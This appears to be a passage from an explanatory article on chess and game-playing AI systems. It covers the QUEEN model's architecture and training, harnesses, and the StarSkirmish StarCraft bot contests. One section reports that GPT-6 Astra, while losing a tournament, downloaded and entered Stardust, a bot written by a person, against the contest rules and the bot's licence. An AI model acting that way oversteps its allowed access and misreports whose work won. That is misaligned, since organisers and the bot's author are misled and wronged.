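QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues built at Princeton, directly connects two trained networks. One is a version of Leela's network with 240 million weights, which plays at close to superhuman strength without search but can't produce explanations of its moves. The other is SmolLM3, a general-purpose language model with 3 billion weights and little or no special training in chess. The connection between them adds 470 million weights.

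Leela's network represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one per square, and updates them in each of its 15 layers. The researchers inserted 16 new blocks between SmolLM3's layers, each of which reads the lists from a different stage of Leela's processing. They use a method called cross-attention. The token that SmolLM3 is working on produces a query, and each square produces a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The better a square's key matches the query, the larger its weight. In simplified form,

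new state = old state + g × (sum over the 64 squares of weight × value)

The gate *g* starts at zero, so at first the language model works exactly as it did before. Training opens the gate gradually.

In one of the paper's examples, Black has a pawn on d2. A program gives the FEN to Leela's network, and SmolLM3 uses the 64 lists as it writes an explanation. The recommended move is to promote the pawn with check, and the predicted continuation is that White's king takes the new queen and Black's king takes a rook on e3. The explanation ends with labelled fields that software can read, one of which gives the move as `d1Q+`. Leela's network processes only the position in the FEN, so the language model has to work out the later positions itself.

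The researchers first trained the new blocks to read Leela's numbers, keeping both networks frozen. They used questions with answers that a program could check, in four stages covering where the pieces are now, what they can do now, where they will be after one to eight more moves, and what they could do then. Each later stage repeated some earlier questions to prevent forgetting. The researchers also gave the model a separate token for each square and type of piece, because its usual tokens split square names inconsistently. On new questions, accuracy was 99.97% for the location of pieces, both now and after further moves, 98.97% for what they can do now, and 96.07% for what they could do later.

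Next the model learned to write explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, at low effort, produced 15,000 examples for about $650, and the researchers kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. After training on these examples, the model had a rating of 1782.

Seven rounds of further training followed. They rest on an old principle for judging positions:

value of a position = highest of (−value for the opponent after each move)

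If three moves leave the opponent with values of −0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, they are worth 0.2, −0.5 and −1.1 to the player, so the position is worth 0.2. QUEEN's training applies the same idea to prose:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst one.
2. The model explains the position after each of the three moves.
3. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the program moves to that position and starts again from there.
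4. Otherwise, a larger language model combines the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position.
5. If Stockfish judges the new line of play better than the old one where they first differ, the explanation joins the training set.

A round usually produced about 250,000 examples. The model's ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so any single change, including the fall in the fifth round, could be luck, but the total gain of 915 points is too large for that. QUEEN doesn't search or consult Stockfish when it plays, but its training relied on Stockfish to find mistakes, supply missing moves, correct numerical evaluations and filter the results.

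### What Leela contributes to QUEEN

QUEEN's first move avoided a mistake in 97.1% of 1,000 positions, compared with 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same positions. QUEEN's rate would be about one mistake in 40 moves. Its full lines of play were free of mistakes 66.6% of the time, compared with 63.0% for Gemini, a difference small enough to be chance. This makes sense if Leela's network mainly helps with the position it is given.

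The explanations were also less reliable than the moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a judge, scored them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, below Gemini's 3.30 and Sol's own 3.61. Sol may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

To measure Leela's contribution, they replaced its network with a plain list of the pieces and their squares and repeated the training up to the seeded stage. The rating fell from 1782 to 514. But 514 is probably the lowest rating the calculation can give, since C1-4B, another chess language model, received the same rating after losing all 32 of its games. The model may be stronger than its rating, because a player rated 1300 would also usually lose every game against these opponents.

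The puzzle results show large differences between players that the rating of 514 does not reflect. The seeded model's first move avoided a mistake on 73.9% of tactical puzzles. The figure was 9.7% without Leela's network, 1.3% with the network but without the four stages of questions, and 43.2% for C1-4B.

The researchers also tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and invents a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN's move differed from Leela's 53.8% of the time. This rules out plain copying in these positions, but copying would matter least there, and QUEEN could still follow Leela closely whenever only one move is good.

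GPT-5.6 Sol was not needed for the playing strength. In another version, a program filled in templates using features from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation.

| Source of the first explanations | Seeded model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 |
| Stockfish templates | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 |

### Legal moves, retries and memory

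A harness can also help without choosing moves. Suppose the model answers `Nd4` in the pinned-knight position. The harness tests the move on its own board, rejects it and reports that the move exposes the king. The model then tries `Bd7`, and the harness accepts it and records the new position for the next turn. A list of legal moves would have ruled out `Nd4` from the start, and such lists raised several models' scores in the earlier tests. But the list still leaves 27 moves to choose from, and neither the list nor the retry shows which is best.

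These aids help most when a model's moves are reasonable but sometimes illegal. *AutoHarness* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition. The researchers had Flash write its own harness and revise the code over a few rounds of feedback from the game. The resulting harnesses prevented every illegal move in 145 text games and let Flash outperform the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

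In 16 single-player games, Flash wrote programs that made all the decisions, so the language model wasn't needed during play. These programs earned a higher average reward than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2 at high effort. Flash did much of the work of building its harness, but these results don't show that the model would do better without one.

Memory can matter as much as the rules, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. In chess, a FEN holds almost everything needed to choose a move, so memory adds less. It can still preserve a plan or a note about how the opponent tends to play.

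### StarSkirmish

Writing a program is a good way to play a game that moves faster than a model can think. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models play StarCraft: Brood War directly through coding agents. In this 1998 strategy game, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Over 171 matches, no model got past beginner level. Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest listed effort setting, but it took only about 13 actions a minute. Older models tended to play as if the game waited for them, and opponents destroyed them while they were thinking.

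In LLM Skirmish (2026), models wrote strategies as code and revised them over five rounds. The contest grew out of the contrast between models that could code whole projects and models that got stuck in a Pokémon cave. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a later contest, run by Kai McPheeters, in which models write a program, or bot, that plays Brood War. Each model had an hour to write its bot in C++, starting from one that only mined resources. It could compile the bot, play practice games and read transcripts of them. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first among the models, but ranked below the best bots written by people.

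On 2 October 2026, viewers were watching the two models compete in a running contest that also included human-written bots. Kotzer reported in *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (2026), on the games site Kotaku, that Astra had been struggling all day when it downloaded and used Stardust. Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote Stardust in 2020, and it is one of the strongest bots in existence. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. A few hours later, he said Astra could beat top-tier bots. According to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas para intentar vencer* (2026), Astra then had only a bot called Pluto left to face.

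Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models could practise against established bots but weren't allowed to read their source code. Stardust's licence also forbids entering modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without Nielsen's written consent. He added this condition after people entered many slightly altered copies of his earlier bot, Locutus, in tournaments in 2018.

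The Russian report *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота во время турнира StarCraft* (2026) rightly objects to some observers' description of Astra as frustrated, because a sequence of events doesn't establish an emotion or an intention to break the rules. The events do show an agent fixing a weakness without anyone arranging it, since Astra found a better bot when its own kept losing. But Astra hadn't learned to write a bot that good. As Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* points out, any wins with Stardust would have been Nielsen's.

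The later wins are better but imperfect evidence of Astra's own ability. Restoring the code doesn't clear a model's context, and the reports don't mention whether McPheeters did that too. If Astra had looked at Stardust's source, it could have reused some of the ideas.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports a stricter test, published on 15 October, in which the models had no internet access. Astra came first but won only 7% of its games against Stardust and two other top bots, or about 19 of 270 games by the stated schedule.

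The strongest predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. That number partly reflects the model's decisions about when to use the bots as a tool. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early, while still losing to them, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them. Games against strong bots may have exposed faults that weaker bots would have missed. But models that program better may also have finished a working bot sooner and had more time to practise. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 37 out of 100 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

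### Does the skill belong to the model or the system?

The main argument for crediting the whole system is that nobody plays chess with a bare language model, since even the simplest test needs software to pass on its moves. People also use notes and calculators, and a model that picks the right tool has shown a useful skill. The opposing argument is that if any tool counts, every model with access to Stockfish is a superhuman chess player, and scores no longer distinguish between models.

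It helps to ask what happens when the added part disappears, and what happens when a simple script replaces the language model.

| System | Without the added part | With a script in place of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Engine call | Model plays at its own strength | Plays just as well |
| Code world model | Model chooses moves itself | Nobody writes the program |
| QUEEN | Seeded version loses every game | Leela's network plays better, but explains nothing |
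| Legal-move list and retries | More illegal moves | Legal but random play |

By this test, when a language model calls a chess engine, the chess skill belongs to the engine. With a code world model, the language model gets credit for turning the rules into a program, and the search for finding the moves. QUEEN's strength comes largely from Leela, and the language model turns Leela's output into sentences.

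Credit for a system's score can't always be divided among its parts. The seeded QUEEN scored 73.9% on tactical puzzles. Removing Leela lowered that by 64 percentage points, and removing the question stages instead lowered it by 73. The two drops add up to far more than the original score because each part is nearly useless without the other.

A benchmark meant to compare models should give them all the same harness, block access to ready-made solutions and report any help they receive. A benchmark meant to compare products should let each company use its own harness, and report the cost and the tools as well as the score. The September version of StarSkirmish ran every model in one neutral harness, and the October version used each company's own coding agent. Opus 5.5 tied with Astra in September but was well behind it in October. The new harnesses may not be the reason, because McPheeters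 also raised the reasoning effort and changed the scoring and the opponents.

For someone who only wants strong chess moves, running Stockfish directly is cheaper and more reliable than asking a language model to call it. A student who wants to know why a move is good needs something closer to QUEEN, and should check its explanations. A company that relies on a model with tools should test the complete system, including what happens when a tool is unavailable or its licence forbids the intended use. Outside a contest, it is often sensible to download a good existing program.

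### When there is no ready module

Stockfish can't help with a game whose rules it isn't programmed to follow. If a new chess variant allowed pinned pieces to move, Stockfish would still exclude those moves and give wrong advice without warning. A language model can adapt a code world model to the variant by changing only the function that lists legal moves. Writing a program is therefore the most flexible of these approaches, provided that somebody can state the rules and a program can test them.

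Bhaskar and colleagues suggest applying QUEEN's method to robotics and computer use, but it requires a network that is already good at the task, as Leela is at chess, and something like Stockfish to catch mistakes. Tax returns, for example, follow legal rules, but there is no equivalent of Leela for preparing them and no engine that can grade every possible decision in a fraction of a second.

Even complete rules may not be enough. In gin rummy, when the recorded games no longer revealed the hidden cards, Gemini's program for guessing them passed fewer than 10% of its tests on new games. A harness could still have offered notes and retries, but the model would have had to correct the program itself, and it hadn't managed to in 500 calls.
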